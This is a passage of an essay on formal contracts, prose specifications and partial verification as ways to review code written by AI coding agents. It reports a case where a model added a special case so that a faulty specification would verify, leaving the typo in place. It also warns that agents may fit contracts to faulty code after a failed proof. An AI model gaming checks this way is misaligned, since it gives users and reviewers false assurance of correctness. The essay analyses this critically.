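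All four could be right, since a contract can take far less work to write than seL4's proof and still take more than the code. But none of them compares reading a contract with reading code, which is what we need to know to tell whether contracts make review less work. Reading a contract should be easier than writing one, but people misread even short contracts. For example, the experts who labelled the two-line contract for common elements "strong" had misread it.

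De Moura and Kleppmann both expect AI to help by translating between formal contracts and plain language. Kleppmann acknowledges that subtleties may get lost but considers the risk manageable. Vojdani describes a case where such a translation worked. A user asked for a sequence that starts 0, 0, 1 and continues by adding earlier terms, but typed n − 4 where n − 3 was intended:

```
f(n) = f(n-1) + f(n-2) + f(n-4)
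```

The formula for f(3) now needed f(−1), which doesn't exist, so the specification failed to verify. The model added a special case, f(3) = 1, and left the typo in place. Everything then verified, but f(5) came out as 3 instead of 4. The error showed up when a model translated the formal version back into English, though a user who only glanced at that translation could still have missed it.

### Unreadable proofs and unstable specifications

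De Millo and colleagues predicted in 1979 that program verification would fail. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, discuss it and use it, but that nobody would read the long, tedious proof of a real program. They also thought automatic verifiers would not solve the problem, because a complex system always has some flaw, so a programmer who submitted one would never see the message "VERIFIED".

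This part of their argument has not held up. Verifiers now accept whole systems such as seL4 and the garbage collector that F*'s agents wrote. People don't have to read the proofs, as long as they trust the checker and the contract. Leslie Lamport, who designed TLA+, objected at the time in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note on the letter, he complained that De Millo and colleagues had compared sensible engineering without verification with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

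Their objection to specifications has held up better. They wrote that an algorithm's specification is concise and can stay the same for decades, but a real system's specification is often about as large as the system and changes daily or even hourly. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* makes a similar case today, although Galois does formal verification for clients. Clients asked for a specification may produce two slides or a 7,000-page document in semi-structured prose. When Galois then finds that the system doesn't match it, the client may answer that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago.

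PDF shows how this can happen even with a published standard and many independent programs. Users tend to blame the PDF reader when a file doesn't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. Galois could not say whether most files in a large collection of PDFs were good or bad. After several years of work, its formal specification of PDF didn't match what real readers do or capture what they ought to do.

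Galois says verification suits compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels well, because they have clear boundaries and stable specifications that people agree on. It expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify all of these systems and then get stuck, because proofs don't help people decide what they want.

Lahiri answers that a specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. A team can start with a few tests for the cases where a request is most ambiguous, as TiCoder does, and add contracts where reliability matters more. At the other extreme, a system called 3DGen turned the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions of 20 network formats, and a compiler produced provably correct parsers from them. Those formats are well defined, unlike PDF. Lahiri also concedes that it is unclear what a postcondition would mean for some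 software, such as a machine-learning pipeline.

Meyer proposes handling changing requirements by developing the contract and the code together. The engineer specifies a little, implements a little and tries to verify it, then corrects whichever part is wrong. De Millo and colleagues had already objected that a proof has value only if people derive the specification and the program independently, and that they lose this independence once they revise each to suit the other. The objection is serious for coding agents, which may respond to a failed proof by fitting the contract to faulty code.

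A team can keep some independence by letting the agent propose changes to the contract but having a person approve each one against what the users need. The more often the contract changes, the more work this takes. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) attributes the rarity of formal verification to the effort of writing and maintaining a model, which has outweighed the benefits. Agents make it much easier to redo a proof after a change, but someone still has to decide what the new contract should require.

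Careful reading may also not be enough to decide whether a contract describes what the customer wants. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* quotes sceptics who argue that only quick rounds of feedback show whether software does what the customer wants. A customer may approve a contract on paper, then notice a misunderstanding after five minutes with a prototype.

### Specifications in prose

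Many teams already write specifications for their agents in ordinary English. GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, organises AI coding around written requirements. Lahiri says that this makes code easier to trace back to a requirement, but that the requirements remain "informal and uncheckable".

Suppose such a document describes a function that returns "the position of the item in the list". An agent can write code from this English sentence, but a verifier can't use it, because proof obligations have to be calculated from a formula. The sentence doesn't specify which position to return if the item occurs twice, or what to return if it is missing. Somebody has to decide both before anything can be proved, and if the agent decides, it is writing its own contract.

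A language model can compare the code with the prose and may catch mistakes, but its opinion is not a proof.

Prose also goes out of date without anyone noticing. *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, an article by a programmer, complains of specification files that go unread and design documents that are out of date before anyone approves them. It argues that reviewers need a machine-checkable specification before they can safely skip reading the implementation. If code stops matching a formal contract, the next proof fails, whereas a mismatch with an English description triggers no failure.

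A contract can't fully replace prose, which everyone on a team can read and which can describe requirements such as a pleasant interface or a reusable library. Galois points out that informal specifications can be "wrong but useful", because the people who read them fill in the gaps. Meyer warns that this tolerance may disappear when AI generates the code, because the code will follow the requirements even where they are wrong. Agents also fill gaps, but not always well, as the rate-limiter exercise showed.

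### Contracts for a few critical interfaces

A team can also limit formal contracts to code where a mistake would do the most damage. Livshits recommends this for large systems, with types and random tests elsewhere. People then have only a few contracts to review, and the rest of the code can change freely.

Amazon's Cedar, a system for deciding who may access what, uses proofs in this partial way. According to Vojdani, the team wrote a simple working model of Cedar and proved properties of it, first in Dafny and later in Lean. The production code is ordinary Rust, and nobody has proved it correct. The team runs the model and the Rust code on millions of generated inputs and investigates every difference, and uses other random tests for parts that the model leaves out. The team found 4 bugs in the component that validates access policies while working on the proofs, and found 21 more bugs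 through the tests.

This method can miss a difference that occurs on only a few inputs. Vojdani gives the example of a verified Dafny routine for absolute values and a Java version of it. On 1,000 test inputs, the two disagreed once, at −2,147,483,648. Java's 32-bit integers end at 2,147,483,647, so the Java version returns the negative number unchanged, while the Dafny proof is about integers of any size. Purely random inputs would almost never include that number, so the tests have to include extreme values deliberately.

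The code around a critical interface can also do harm while every contract holds. Suppose a bank has a contract only for the function that moves money:

```
Transfer(from, to, amount)
    requires  from ≠ to  and  0 < amount ≤ balance[from]
    ensures   balance[from] falls by amount
    ensures   balance[to] rises by amount
    modifies  only these two balances
```

A person can review this contract in a few minutes. If the code verifies, a permitted call can't create money, lose money or touch a third account. Suppose an agent then writes the payment form that calls Transfer, and the form has no contract. No verifier checks that the form respects the precondition, so Transfer has to check it at run time. If the form can write directly to the table of balances, it can bypass Transfer, so the bank also has to restrict access to the table, for instance with capabilities.

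Even with both protections, the form could take the recipient from the wrong field or submit the same payment twice, and Transfer would meet its contract on every call. Someone still has to test the form or read its code to catch such faults.
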